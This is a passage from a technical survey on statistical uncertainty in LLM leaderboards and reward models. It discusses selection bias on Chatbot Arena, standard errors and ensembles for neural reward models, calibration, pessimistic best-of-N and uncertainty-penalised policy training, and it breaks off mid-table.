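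Researchers have extended the idea to leaderboards on which all models answer the same benchmark questions. In the experiments in *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026), the new method's ranks stayed valid under continuous monitoring, but those from the usual fixed-sample method did not. The new method needed 6.2% of a full run of MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, to settle whether each model was in the top three. Fixed-sample methods could establish more at an early check planned in advance, and the new method's guarantee does not cover adaptive selection of questions. *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (2026) controls the chance of ever reporting a false lead between any two models. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it established 41 of 45 pairwise differences after two repetitions of the test. Both papers use benchmark scores,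 so their results give little indication of how many human comparisons a similar guarantee would need.

### Publishing the best of several results

Freedom to stop at any time does not include freedom to choose which model's result to publish. Suppose a developer tests ten equally good variants on separate votes and publishes only the highest score, with an ordinary 95% interval. Each variant has a 2.5% chance of an interval that lies wholly above the truth. The highest score has such an interval whenever at least one variant does, which happens with probability

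1 − 0.975¹⁰ = 22%.

Suppose ten equally accurate reward model variants are scored with independent, normally distributed errors, and only the highest score is published. The published score is on average 1.54 standard errors too high, although each of the ten scores is unbiased on its own. With 27 variants, the probability that the published score's 95% confidence interval lies entirely above the true value is about 50%.

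*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta had 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena shortly before it released Llama 4. The researchers, some of whom had submitted models to the site themselves, audited 2 million votes and 243 models. They found that a few providers could test many variants privately and withhold scores. They also entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The intervals extended about 20 points on either side, so the 17-point gap is well within what chance could produce.

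At that level of noise, the best of ten identical copies would gain about 17 points on average, and the best of 27 about 22. The paper's simulated gains are larger, though one passage gives about 100 points from 10 variants and another gives about 50 from 20. Its variants differ in true skill, so part of the gain comes from finding a better model rather than from error in the score.

Arena's organizers replied that the paper contained factual errors, that its simulation was flawed, and that they publish a score only for the model a provider releases. That policy does not remove the bias, because a provider can release the variant with the luckiest score. Computing the published score only from votes cast after that choice would remove the bias. If the score pools nine new votes with every old one, the winner's score is still about half a standard error too high. Without new votes, an interval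 that allows for ten variants has to extend 2.81 standard errors on either side instead of 1.96. Readers can make this adjustment only if they know how many variants the provider tested, which supports the paper's recommendation to publish every score.

Singh and colleagues also found very uneven sampling. Models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of a day's votes, compared with at most 3.3% for Reka, a smaller company. Over equal periods at these rates, the less sampled model's score would have a standard error about three times as large. Uneven sampling alone does not bias the scores if the preference model is correct, and weighting could correct the mix of pairs if Arena recorded its selection probabilities. Singh and colleagues conclude that Arena was not following its published rule and recommend that it return to it.

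Weighting cannot help once the probability of sampling a model is practically zero. Singh and colleagues count 205 models that Arena had almost stopped sampling without announcing it, compared with 47 on its official list of retired models. The share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A retired model's score then reflects an older mix of prompts, and it also affects the scores of the models it was compared with. Singh and colleagues also simulated four models whose strengths differed between two tasks, and changed the mix of tasks halfway through. Retiring one model at that point changed the final ranks of all four.

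## Reward models built on large neural networks

The standard errors for a linear reward model come from an expansion around the fitted θ, where the total score is zero and H describes how quickly the score changes with θ. Most reward models are neural networks with billions of parameters, for which this expansion is usually impossible to compute and often wrong.

For a reward model with 8 billion parameters, H has 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries and would take about 256 exabytes to store. It would also have no inverse. In a network, the difference between the gradients of the two rewards replaces z. Each comparison adds information only in the direction of that difference, so with 100,000 comparisons, H is zero in all but 100,000 directions.

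The optimum is not unique either. Swapping two hidden units together with their connections changes the parameters but none of the rewards, so the standard error of a single parameter means little. The standard error of a reward difference is still meaningful, but separate training runs can end at optima that give different values for that difference.

Developers also stop training early, because a large network can memorize its comparisons. *RewardUQ*, for example, makes one pass through the data. Stopping early leaves the total score nonzero at the final parameters. If training continues, the fitted probabilities move toward the observed choices, which distorts both H and M. Suppose annotators split 70–30 on every pair, but a network that has memorized the data assigns 99% probability to each annotator's choice. Each comparison then contributes 0.0099 to H and 0.0001 to M, when it should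 contribute 0.21 to each. Other things being equal, the model-based variance is 21 times too large, and the sandwich variance is about a fifth of what it should be.

Theory for neural reward models tends to bound the prediction error instead of giving a standard error. Sun and colleagues prove such a bound for a network that takes a fixed vector of d features. Apart from logarithmic factors, the bound shrinks in proportion to N^(−s/(s+d)), where N is the number of comparisons and s grows with the smoothness of the true reward. For s = 4 and d = 4,096, a hundred times as many comparisons would lower this factor by less than half a percent. The bound also contains unknown constants, so it cannot be used to compute an interval.

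### Treating only the last layer as uncertain

The common compromise is to freeze the network and treat only the last layer as uncertain. The earlier formulas then apply again. For a new pair with feature difference z₀, the standard error of the fitted reward difference is

√(z₀ᵀH⁻¹z₀), or √(z₀ᵀH⁻¹MH⁻¹z₀) with the sandwich.

With 4,096 features, H has 16.8 million entries, and an ordinary computer can invert it in seconds. The developer can also group the comparisons by annotator when computing M. This corrects for dependence among each annotator's comparisons, which retraining on the same data would not reveal.

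This standard error leaves out any error in the features. Suppose the network's features do not record whether a cited source exists. Two responses that differ only in this respect have z₀ = 0, so the fitted reward difference and its standard error are both zero. Annotators who check sources might still strongly prefer one of them.

A second problem arises if the developer trained the network, before freezing it, on the same comparisons used to fit the last layer. The features have already adapted to the observed choices, so the errors y − p are too small. Training the network on some comparisons and the last layer on others avoids this. The resulting standard error is valid for the best last layer on top of that network, but it does not account for how the features would have changed with other training data.

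### Thousands of features

Even the last layer can have too many weights for the maximum likelihood estimate to be finite. By Cover's result, 4,096 features require more than about 8,192 comparisons when annotators choose at random. *The phase transition for the existence of the maximum likelihood estimate* (2018) gives the threshold for choices that depend on the features. For 4,096 normally distributed features and true reward differences with a standard deviation of 2.2, it is about 12,600 comparisons. Correlation between the features does not lower this threshold, because a direction in which responses hardly vary can still help separate the data.

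Above the threshold, the estimate is finite but can be poor. Sur and Candès (2018), in *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression*, simulated 4,000 observations with 800 independent features, the same ratio as 20,480 comparisons with 4,096 features. The true log-odds had a standard deviation of 2.2. The fitted weights were about 1.5 times too large, which would turn a true reward difference of 2 into about 3 and a choice probability of 88% into 95%. For features with no effect, the estimates had a standard deviation of about 4.75, but the textbook standard error was only 2.66. Likelihood-ratio tests at the 5% level falsely indicated an effect for such features 10.8% of the time, and tests at the 0.01% level did so 14 times as often as they should.

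Five or ten observations per feature, which textbooks often treat as safe, are therefore not enough. Earlier theory that Sur and Candès cite guarantees the normal approximation when the number of observations is much larger than the square of the number of features, which is 16.8 million for 4,096 features.

In their theory, the inflation and the extra variance depend on the true weights only through the standard deviation of the log-odds. An analyst can estimate this number and correct for both. In the simulation, dividing the estimates by 1.5 would remove the inflation and leave a standard deviation of 3.17, only 19% above the textbook value. Much of the error is therefore in the scale of the rewards, which does not affect the ranking of two responses. However, the theory assumes independent features and a correct logistic model, and a language model's features are correlated.

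A ridge penalty of strength λ gives a finite estimate for any number of features. In a direction where the comparisons provide information h, the penalized fit keeps a share h/(h + λ) of the unpenalized estimate. The sum of these shares is the effective number of weights. If h is 1,000 in 100 of the 4,096 directions and 1 in the rest, the effective number of weights at λ = 10 is about 460. *The Impact of Regularization on High-dimensional Logistic Regression* (2019) studies penalized logistic regression with many features.

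The penalty heavily biases the estimates in directions with little information. If the true weight in such a direction is 0.5, the estimate averages 0.045 with a standard deviation of 0.09. A sandwich interval around the estimate would almost never contain 0.5.

A debiased estimator removes this bias with one Newton step that ignores the penalty:

θ̂ + H⁻¹S(θ̂).

For a penalized fit, S(θ̂) = λθ̂. In the example, the step adds 10 × 0.045 on average and brings the estimate back to 0.5, but the estimate's standard deviation rises from 0.09 to 1. The wide interval is correct, because the comparisons contain almost no information about this direction. With more features than comparisons, H has no inverse, so the step needs an approximate one, which works only under further assumptions, such as most of the true weights being zero.

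### Ensembles

Developers who use an ensemble usually take the average of its members' scores as the reward and the standard deviation of those scores as the uncertainty. What this standard deviation measures depends on what differs between the members.

If the members of an ensemble differ only in their random seeds, the spread of their predictions measures only variation from training. Training each member on its own bootstrap sample adds chance variation in the comparisons and in the annotators' choices. If the developer resamples whole annotators, the spread also includes differences between annotators.

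The spread between ensemble members also differs from the error of their average. Suppose the reward difference for one pair varies with a standard deviation of 0.4 because of training and 0.3 because of which comparisons the developer collected. Ten members with different seeds have a spread of 0.4. The error of their average is √(0.3² + 0.4²/10) = 0.33, because averaging reduces only the training variation. Four times as many comparisons would reduce this error to 0.20, but the spread would stay at 0.4 if the training variation did not change.

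To save computation, developers often share most of the network between ensemble members. *RewardUQ* tests this with 20 small heads on a frozen network, each with two layers of 128 units, and with eight low-rank adapters, which add a small trainable correction to the frozen weights. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, an adapter of rank 16 has 131,072 parameters, compared with 16.8 million in the full weight matrix. Unlike the heads, adapters can change the network's features. If all members are trained on the same comparisons, both designs capture only the variation that training introduces in the heads or adapters.

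Heads trained on the same comparisons may become nearly identical. *RewardUQ* therefore penalizes each head for moving away from its own random starting point. For a linear head, this has a simple interpretation. If the starting weights come from a normal distribution with variance 1/λ and the penalty has strength λ, the variance between heads in a direction with information h is

λ/(h + λ)², compared with a Bayesian posterior variance of 1/(h + λ).

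With λ = 10, the spread is 95% of the posterior standard deviation where h = 1, but only 10% where h = 1,000. It is therefore about right where data are scarce and far too small where data are plentiful. Giving each head its own bootstrap sample adds h/(h + λ)² to the variance, which brings the total to exactly 1/(h + λ) if the comparisons are independent and the preference model is correct. The heads in *RewardUQ* are nonlinear and do not use bootstrap samples, so this calculation is only a rough guide to their behavior.

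### Dropout

Dropout sets a random fraction of a network's internal values to zero. It was first used to prevent overfitting during training, but Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed in 2016 that it could also measure uncertainty. The developer needs to train only one network, keeps dropout on after training, computes each reward many times with different random values set to zero, and uses the standard deviation of the results as the measure of uncertainty.

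*RewardUQ* uses 20 dropout patterns per response, applied just before the last layer of a language model trained by DPO. The implicit reward is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio between the trained model's probability for the response and the original model's.

The dropout rate largely determines the spread. In a linear last layer with dropout rate q, where the remaining values are scaled up to keep the average unchanged, the variance of a reward difference is

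q/(1 − q) × Σ θ_j²z_j².

This formula does not include the number of comparisons. For one cited source with a fitted weight of 0.85 and a dropout rate of 10%, the standard deviation is 0.28 after both 100 and 10,000 comparisons, while the standard error falls from 0.22 to 0.02. In a deep network, training can change the spread indirectly by changing the weights, but dropout does not directly measure any of the four sources of error.

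### Laplace approximation and posterior sampling

The Laplace approximation replaces the posterior with a normal distribution centered at the posterior's peak, with variance (H + λI)⁻¹. For the last layer, this is the textbook variance with a ridge penalty. It captures chance variation in the comparisons and choices if the preference model is correct, but it does not capture variation from training.

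Approximating H makes the method feasible for more parameters but can remove important information. A common shortcut keeps only the diagonal entries. In the earlier example with 400 comparisons, the differences in length and number of sources had a correlation of 0.9, and each weight had a standard error of 0.23. Using only the diagonal of H would reduce the calculated standard error to 0.10. Another option is to apply the approximation to an adapter, which has far fewer parameters than the full network.

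Daniel Brown and colleagues avoided the normal approximation in 2020 with Bayesian REX, which they tested on Atari games. They first trained a network to produce a short list of features without using any preferences, then froze it and sampled the last layer's weights, θ, from their posterior. At each step, the sampler proposes a small change to θ. It always accepts the change if the posterior density increases, and otherwise accepts it with a probability equal to the ratio of the new density to the old. Because the features are fixed, the developer can compute them once, and each step then needs only a few multiplications per comparison. They drew 100,000 samples in about five minutes on a laptop.

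Posterior samples can describe skewed uncertainty, as in the earlier example where 396 of 400 annotators chose a. Like a last-layer Laplace approximation, the method still assumes that the features are known, the comparisons are independent and the preference model is correct.

The sandwich estimator does not need the last two assumptions if M is clustered. In the earlier example with 20 annotators who made 500 comparisons each, a Laplace approximation with a weak prior would give a standard error of 0.020, but the actual standard error was 0.114. A last-layer sandwich estimator clustered by annotator would give a standard error much closer to the actual one.

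The Laplace approximation has an advantage over the sandwich estimator where data are scarce. In the direction with h = 1, λ = 10 and a true weight of 0.5, the penalized estimate averages 0.045. The Laplace standard error is 1/√11 = 0.30, so its interval contains the true weight about 93% of the time. The sandwich standard error is only 0.09, so its interval almost always misses the true weight. The advantage depends on the prior, which here has a standard deviation of 0.32. If the true weight were 1, both intervals would almost always miss it.

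Sandwich corrections could in principle extend beyond the last layer by using gradients in place of features, but early stopping and memorized choices would then cause the problems described above. *RewardUQ* tests no sandwich or clustered estimator, so its results do not show whether one would improve on the Laplace approximation for preference data.

The table lists which sources of error each method includes in its spread or standard error. When the preference model is wrong, the best-fitting reward can differ from what people value, and none of the methods includes that difference.

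| Method | Comparisons and choices | Annotators and prompts | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different seeds, same data | No | No | Yes |
| Different seeds, resampled comparisons | Yes | Only if each appears once | Yes |
| Different seeds, resampled annotators | Yes | Annotators only | Yes |
| Heads or adapters, same data | No | No | Partly |
| Dropout | Not directly | No | No |
| Last-layer Laplace or posterior sampling | If the model is correct | No | No |
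| Last-layer clustered sandwich | Yes | Those used as clusters | No |

### Ten heads on one network

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, measured how much rewards vary across ten identically trained reward models. They used RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs in which the better response is known. For each pair, they computed the variance, across the ten models, of the better response's reward and of the difference between the two rewards.

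| Category | Reward of the better response, mean variance | Reward difference, mean variance | Reward difference, median variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.22 | 2.37 | 1.38 |
| Chat-Hard | 4.95 | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| Safety | 5.56 | 1.56 | 0.85 |
| Reasoning | 4.71 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

On the reward scale of 1 to 20, the standard deviation for a single response is a little over 2. If the errors for the two responses were unrelated and equally large, the difference between their rewards would have twice the variance of a single reward, or about 8 to 11. The actual values are much lower because most of the disagreement between models affects both responses equally and cancels. The remaining variance shows that the models disagree about the size of the gap, but it doesn't show how often they disagree about which response is better.

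The ten models are ten linear heads on one network. Banerjee and colleagues first used about 50,000 comparisons to train a 2-billion-parameter language model with a single head. They then froze the network, added nine more heads and trained all ten together for half a pass through the same data.

With 2,048 features and this many comparisons, the logistic regression should have a single optimum, so all ten heads would become identical if trained to convergence. Their disagreement therefore comes mainly from differences in starting weights that remain after half a pass through the data, and from the first head's longer training. More training would remove most of this disagreement without adding any information about what people prefer.

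The low variance for reasoning is not evidence of accurate rewards either. Some of these pairs contain two nearly identical pieces of code, one of which has a bug. The two versions probably have similar features, so all the heads would give them similar rewards whether or not the network had detected the bug.

The spread estimated from ten members is also imprecise. If their rewards are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation runs from 0.69 to 1.83 times the observed value. In a simulation by Banerjee and colleagues, decisions based on variances estimated from three members were worse than decisions that ignored uncertainty, but five members were enough to make them better.

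### Members that are wrong together

In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues used disagreement within an ensemble of reward models to choose which comparisons to request. Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving tested the idea for language models in 2022. They trained each member on its own bootstrap sample with a differently initialized last layer, but all the members started from the same pretrained language model. The ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated, but the disagreement between members was only weakly correlated with the error. Choosing comparisons by disagreement worked no better than choosing them at random. Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too similar because they shared a pretrained model.

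Suppose, for example, that every ensemble member's reward difference contains the same error, with a standard deviation of 1, plus an individual error with a standard deviation of 0.3. Ten members then have a spread of about 0.3, but their average is off by about 1. An interval of ±1.96 times the spread around that average would cover the true difference only 44% of the time. Adding members does not help, because averaging reduces only the individual errors.

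A shared pretrained network produces such errors if its features leave out something that matters or fail to separate two traits. For example, if it represents confident writing and correct content in nearly the same way, every head on top of it will tend to reward confident mistakes. The members also share annotators and a preference model. Bootstrapping changes how often each annotator's choices appear, but all members still learn from the same small group.

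In 2023, Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues compared ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members differed only in the seed for reward training. Separate pretraining gave better results when language models were optimized for the ensemble's reward, but all the members still shared some error patterns that optimization could exploit. Separate pretraining also takes far more compute than adding heads to a single network.

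### RewardUQ

*RewardUQ* compares the small heads, the adapters, dropout and a last-layer Laplace approximation under the same conditions. The researchers trained each method on three preference data sets, with about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons, and tested it on RewardBench. The networks had between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters, but adapters and dropout were used only on those with up to 4 billion because they require more computation.

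Each method gives an interval for every reward. *RewardUQ* calls a prediction confident if the intervals of the two responses do not overlap. The main score rewards confident correct predictions and penalizes confident wrong ones. If w is the share of pairs ranked correctly, C the share that is correct and confident, and F the share that is wrong and confident, the score is

C/(w + 0.2(1 − w)) − F/((1 − w) + 0.2w).

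A model that ranks 80% of pairs correctly scores 0.46 if it is confident and right on 50% of all pairs and confident and wrong on 5%. It would score 0.40 if every interval had zero width, because all its predictions would then be confident. The score thus measures how well a method's uncertainty separates right from wrong predictions, with some weight on accuracy, but not whether its intervals have the right width.

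The Laplace approximation had the highest score in most settings, but the ensemble of small heads did better on the smallest data set, UltraFeedback. The researchers concluded that the size of the network and its starting point mattered most. Methods that freeze the network improved greatly when the network came from a reward model already trained on about 26 million preference pairs. When it came from a general-purpose language model, they did worse than adapters and dropout, which can adjust the features.

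This result fits the earlier point about features, since a last layer can use only the information that the network's features contain. It also shows that the uncertainty estimate is incomplete, because the 26 million earlier pairs contain errors and a last-layer formula treats everything the network learned from them as known.

Gains in the score diminished as networks grew larger. *RewardUQ* attributes this to overconfidence, because the share of confident wrong predictions fell more slowly than the other measures improved. For the ensemble of small heads on a general-purpose network, the bounds also became much less well calibrated at 32 billion parameters.

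The comparison is limited in what it can show about people because, according to the survey by Liu and colleagues, the feedback in UltraFeedback comes from AI systems. If one system labels all the comparisons, the data effectively have a single annotator, and none of the tested methods can measure how the reward would change with a different one.

### Calibrated probabilities and coverage

*RewardUQ* also measures calibration, or how closely predicted probabilities match observed outcomes. It groups pairs with similar predictions and averages the gap between the predicted and observed shares over the groups. This gap was below 0.10 for most methods and settings. A second measure uses the upper and lower bounds of each probability and counts an error only when the observed share lies beyond a bound. This error was typically below 0.04, but intervals of unlimited width would score zero.

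Neither measure shows that intervals for the reward contain its true value. Suppose a reward model predicts a 70% chance for each of 1,000 pairs, but the true probability is 90% for half of them and 50% for the other half. The observed share is 70%, so the predictions are perfectly calibrated. The fitted reward difference is 0.85 for every pair, while the true differences are 2.20 and 0. With a standard error of 0.1, every interval runs from 0.65 to 1.04, and none contains the true difference. The bounds also pass the second test, because the group average lies between them.

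The intervals in *RewardUQ* are not designed for a particular coverage level either. They extend two standard deviations on either side of the estimate for ensembles and dropout, but only half a standard deviation for the Laplace approximation. The Laplace method also leaves out the factor p(1 − p) when computing H, to allow faster updates as new comparisons arrive. Since p(1 − p) is at most 0.25, the computed standard deviation is at most half the textbook standard error wherever the data outweigh the penalty. The interval then extends at most a quarter of a standard error each way, so its coverage is at most about 20% even if all the textbook assumptions hold.

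The bounds for a choice probability combine the top of one response's interval with the bottom of the other's, which ignores the correlation between the two errors. Suppose each reward has a textbook standard error of 1, so that each interval extends 0.25 on either side of the estimate and the bounds for the difference extend 0.5. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the difference has a standard error of 0.45 and the coverage is 74%. If they are uncorrelated, the standard error is 1.41 and the coverage is 28%. The standard error of the difference, √(z₀ᵀH⁻¹z₀), accounts for this correlation. It also excludes uncertainty about features of the prompt, which are zero in z₀.

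Testing coverage requires a known true reward. A developer can use an existing reward model as the truth, simulate annotators who choose according to it, train a new reward model on their choices, and check whether the intervals contain the true reward differences. Repeating this with new simulated choices measures the coverage for each pair. The simulation should include annotators with different tastes and a true reward that the new model cannot reproduce exactly, because otherwise it tests the method only under favorable assumptions.

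## From uncertain parameters to reward differences and choices

Developers use reward models to compare responses, so they usually need the uncertainty of a reward difference rather than that of a single weight. In a linear reward model, the fitted difference between a and b is θ̂·z. If V is the estimated covariance matrix of θ̂, the variance of this difference is

zᵀVz.

V can be H⁻¹, a sandwich estimate or the covariance matrix of bootstrap refits. Any uncertainty that V leaves out is also missing from the standard error of the reward difference. In the earlier example with 20 annotators, the weight on sources had a model-based standard error of 0.020 and an actual one of 0.114. For two responses that differ only by three sources, the corresponding standard errors of the reward difference are 0.06 and 0.34.

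Computing zᵀVz requires the covariances between the weights as well as their standard errors. In the earlier example where length and number of sources had a correlation of 0.9, each weight had a standard error of 0.23. For a response that is one unit longer and has one more unit of sources, the reward difference has a standard error of 0.10, because the errors in the two weights largely offset each other. If the response has one more unit of sources but is one unit shorter, a combination annotators rarely saw, the errors add up and the standard error is 0.45.

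### Why adding the variances is wrong

Writing z as φ_a − φ_b and expanding gives

zᵀVz = φ_aᵀVφ_a + φ_bᵀVφ_b − 2φ_aᵀVφ_b.

The first two terms are the variances of the two rewards, and the last is twice their covariance. Both rewards use the same θ̂, so their errors are correlated. When the responses are similar, the errors mostly cancel.

Suppose V is the identity matrix and the features are (1, 0.9) for a and (1, 0.7) for b. The rewards have variances of 1.81 and 1.49 and a covariance of 1.63, so the variance of their difference is 1.81 + 1.49 − 2(1.63) = 0.04. Leaving out the covariance gives a standard error of 1.82 instead of 0.20, about nine times too large.

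About 60% of the excess comes from the feature that equals 1 for both responses. Comparisons between these responses give no information about that feature's weight, so the weight's variance has to come from a prior or penalty. With a prior variance of 100 instead of 1, the sum of the two variances would be 201.3, but the variance of the difference would still be 0.04.

Liu and colleagues, whose model lets annotators differ in consistency, add the two rewards' variances when testing whether one response is better than another. They argue that the responses are independent given the prompt because two different language models wrote them. But the errors in both rewards come from the same θ̂, however the responses were written. For dependent responses, they offer an upper bound on the variance of the difference, the square of the sum of the two standard errors. In the example, this bound gives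 a standard error of 2.57, almost 13 times the correct value. The probability bounds in *RewardUQ*, which combine separate intervals, use the same arithmetic.

The upper bound is never smaller than zᵀVz. Adding the variances can give too small a value, because the covariance is negative when the errors in the two rewards tend to have opposite signs. For a single feature with values 0.5 and −0.5 and a coefficient of variance 1, the sum is 0.5 but the correct variance is 1. This is the worst case, and a nominal 95% interval based on the sum would have 83% coverage. Neither shortcut corrects for a V that is too small, for example because it ignores repeated choices by the same annotators.

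Wide intervals reduce the risk of declaring a false winner, but they can hide real differences. Liu and colleagues compared responses by two language models, Zephyr-7B and Dolly-7B, to 805 prompts, and counted a tie whenever the interval included zero. Zephyr's win rate was 50.4%, or only six more wins than losses. This could be because the models are equally good by this reward, or because most of the prompts were ties.

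The two published intervals suggest that ignoring the correlation between the two responses' errors matters. The fitted difference is 0.02 for a film review and 1.55 for a cocktail recipe, yet both intervals extend 1.16 on either side. The widths could be this similar for unrelated prompts because a component common to all responses dominates the variances. If the two errors had equal variances and a correlation of 0.9, the correct interval would extend only 0.37 on either side, and many ties could become wins or losses.

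### From a difference to a probability

Suppose the reward difference is 3 with a standard error of 1. Its 95% interval runs from 1.04 to 4.96, and applying σ to both ends gives a choice probability between 74% and 99.3%. A common alternative multiplies the standard error by the slope p(1 − p), but here it gives an interval from 86% to 104%.

A forecast of the next choice should average the choice probability over the uncertainty in the reward difference. If the difference were known to be exactly 3, annotators would choose response a 95% of the time. If it instead follows a normal distribution with mean 3 and standard deviation 1, the average probability is 93%, because σ is flatter above 3 than below it.

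### Many responses at once

Twenty responses to one prompt form 190 pairs. If all 20 were equally good, separate 95% intervals for the reward differences would still exclude zero for an average of 9.5 pairs. A developer who looks at the fitted rewards and then tests the highest-scoring response against the lowest is likely to pick one of these pairs.

Simultaneous 95% intervals have a 95% chance of all being correct. The Bonferroni method divides the 5% error rate by the number of intervals, which raises the multiplier from 1.96 to 3.65 for the 190 pairs among 20 responses. It works for any correlation between the errors, but the intervals can be wider than necessary. If the 20 responses differ in only one feature, every reward difference is a multiple of the same weight, so a multiplier of 1.96 is enough for all 190 pairs.

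The developer can use simulation to find a multiplier that accounts for the correlations. They draw many values of θ from a normal distribution with mean θ̂ and covariance V. For each draw, they divide the error in every reward difference by its standard error and record the largest absolute value. The multiplier is the 95th percentile of these maxima.

Optimization may produce responses nobody listed in advance. Scheffé's method covers every z at once. Its multiplier is the square root of the 95th percentile of a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per weight, which is 2.4 for two weights, 5.6 for 20 and 46 for 2,048. The method assumes that θ̂ is approximately normal and that V is correct, and it does not protect against a wrong preference model.

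### Choosing the highest lower bound

A pessimistic rule guards against overestimated rewards by choosing the response with the highest lower bound instead of the highest fitted reward. If a has a fitted reward of 1.0 with a standard error of 0.1, and b has 1.3 with a standard error of 0.5, the 95% lower bounds are 0.80 and 0.32, so the rule chooses a.

However, the comparisons do not determine where zero lies on the reward scale, and moving zero can change the pessimistic choice. Suppose the estimated weight per source is 0.5 with a standard error of 0.4, and one response has one source while another has three. The table gives their lower bounds when rewards are measured relative to different reference responses.

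| Reference response | Lower bound, one source | Lower bound, three sources | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sources | −0.28 | −0.85 | One source |
| One source | 0 | −0.57 | One source |
| Two sources | −1.28 | −0.28 | Three sources |
| Three sources | −2.57 | 0 | Three sources |

The fitted reward difference is 1 in every row, and only the standard errors of the separate rewards change. The rule favors responses whose reward difference from the reference is estimated precisely, so a developer needs a reference with a practical meaning, such as the response users would otherwise receive. The rule then chooses another response only if the lower bound on its improvement over the reference is positive.

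The lower bound that Liu and colleagues use has no explicit reference, so it implicitly compares each response with a hypothetical one whose network features are all zero. Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan (2024), in *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback*, require the weights to sum to zero, which makes θ identifiable in their setting but is again a convention. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, measure uncertainty relative to the average features of responses from the model before training. They add this uncertainty to the reward to encourage exploration, but subtracting it would give a pessimistic rule with a meaningful reference. Averaging separately for each prompt would also remove the prompt's features.

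### What pessimism guarantees

Suppose each response's interval contains its true reward, measured relative to a fixed reference. Let w(a) be half the width of the interval for response a, and let a* be the response with the highest true reward. The pessimistic choice has the highest lower bound, so its true reward is at least the lower bound of a*. That bound is at most 2w(a*) below the true reward of a*, so the developer loses at most 2w(a*) in reward.

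For the response with the highest fitted reward, â, the corresponding limit is w(a*) + w(â). This limit can be very large because the search may find an â about which the data contain little information. Pessimism requires good data only about the best response. This requirement is called a coverage condition, where "coverage" refers to the responses compared in the data, not to the coverage of an interval.

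*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* proves such a guarantee for linear rewards. It also gives an example with four responses in which choosing the response with the highest fitted reward fails. Annotators compare the first two responses many times but the second and third only once. That single comparison gives a weight the wrong sign at least 26% of the time, and the fitted reward can then favor the first or second response over the fourth, which is best. The expected loss stays above 0.1 however many times annotators compare the first two. The pessimistic rule's loss shrinks to zero as those comparisons increase, because the data cover the fourth response.

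The proof requires a set of plausible θ values that contains the true one, and this set can be very wide. Chowdhury and colleagues give the same kind of guarantee with explicit constants. Their bound divides by the smallest value of p(1 − p) that the assumed range of rewards allows. If rewards can lie anywhere between −5 and 5, that value is 0.000045, even if most comparisons are close to 50–50. They also study annotators who protect their privacy by randomly flipping some choices. At a privacy level that flips 27% of choices, the bound on estimation error is about 2.2 times as large as without flipping.

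Liu and colleagues instead use a large-sample standard error, which does not involve the smallest p(1 − p). They prove that the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√N for N comparisons. But the theorem requires a multiplier large enough for the set to contain all the weights at once, and that multiplier depends on the number of weights. For the 2,048 features in their experiments, Scheffé's method would give a multiplier of about 46, so the theorem does not justify using 1.96.

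### Pessimistic best-of-N

Best-of-N sampling generates N responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest fitted reward. Liu and colleagues tested a pessimistic version on 805 prompts, with up to 128 responses per prompt from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. They scored the selected responses with Eurus-RM-7B, a separate reward model.

| N | Highest fitted reward | Highest lower bound | Gain |
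|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 253.0 | 254.7 | 1.7 |
| 40 | 294.7 | 299.8 | 5.1 |
| 60 | 276.2 | 281.9 | 5.7 |
| 80 | 258.9 | 261.6 | 2.7 |
| 128 | 244.3 | 249.7 | 5.5 |

They also compared pessimistic and ordinary versions of three other selection rules, which adjust the reward for response length or for distance from typical responses. Across the four rules and five values of N, pessimism gave the higher score in 17 of 20 cases. It improved the basic rule's score by between 0.7% and 2.2%, but the results have no standard errors. The 20 cases use the same prompts and overlapping sets of rules, so the 17 wins are much weaker evidence than 17 wins in 20 independent tests.

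The gains are small compared with the loss from searching more widely. Between N = 40 and N = 128, the score fell by about 50 points with either rule, even though a larger set of candidates should make it easier to find a good response. Pessimism did not prevent this loss, possibly because the standard errors are similar across responses, as the two printed intervals suggest, so subtracting them rarely changes the choice. Eurus-RM-7B may share errors with the fitted reward, so human judgments could differ from these scores.

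### Penalties in policy training

A developer can also train a language model on a reward with an uncertainty penalty, instead of choosing among finished responses. A common form replaces the reward R with R − λs², where s² is the variance across an ensemble. Banerjee and colleagues tested this penalty and an alternative that divides by the variance. A language model's policy is the probabilities it assigns to possible responses, and they measured the risk that training produces a policy no better than the original.

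In simulations with 50 to 1,000 possible responses, ordinary training had a risk of 16% to 19%. The risk was 17% to 20% with a penalty of λ = 0.1, and 20% to 33% with λ = 1. Subtracting a fixed amount from a noisy reward does not reduce the noise, and it moves the policy toward responses with little uncertainty, whether or not they are good.

The alternative gives each response the score

(R − c)/s²,

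where c is an average reward for the prompt that gives less weight to uncertain rewards. A response 2 points above c with a standard deviation of 2 gets a score of 0.5, while one 0.5 points above c with a standard deviation of 0.5 gets a score of 2. Banerjee and colleagues prove that, for small enough changes to the policy and normally distributed errors with mean zero, limiting the change according to the full covariance matrix of the errors minimizes the risk. Dividing by the variance is the practical version when the errors of different responses are uncorrelated. In the simulations, the optimal version reduced the risk to between 5% and 7%.

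They then trained two language models with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They computed R and s² from an ensemble of 20 reward models and treated another reward model as the truth. The table gives the risk for the tightest and loosest limits on how far training could move the policy.

| Language model and limit | Ordinary PPO | Penalty, λ = 0.1 | Divided by variance |
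|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B, tight | 15.5% | 15.7% | 14.8% |
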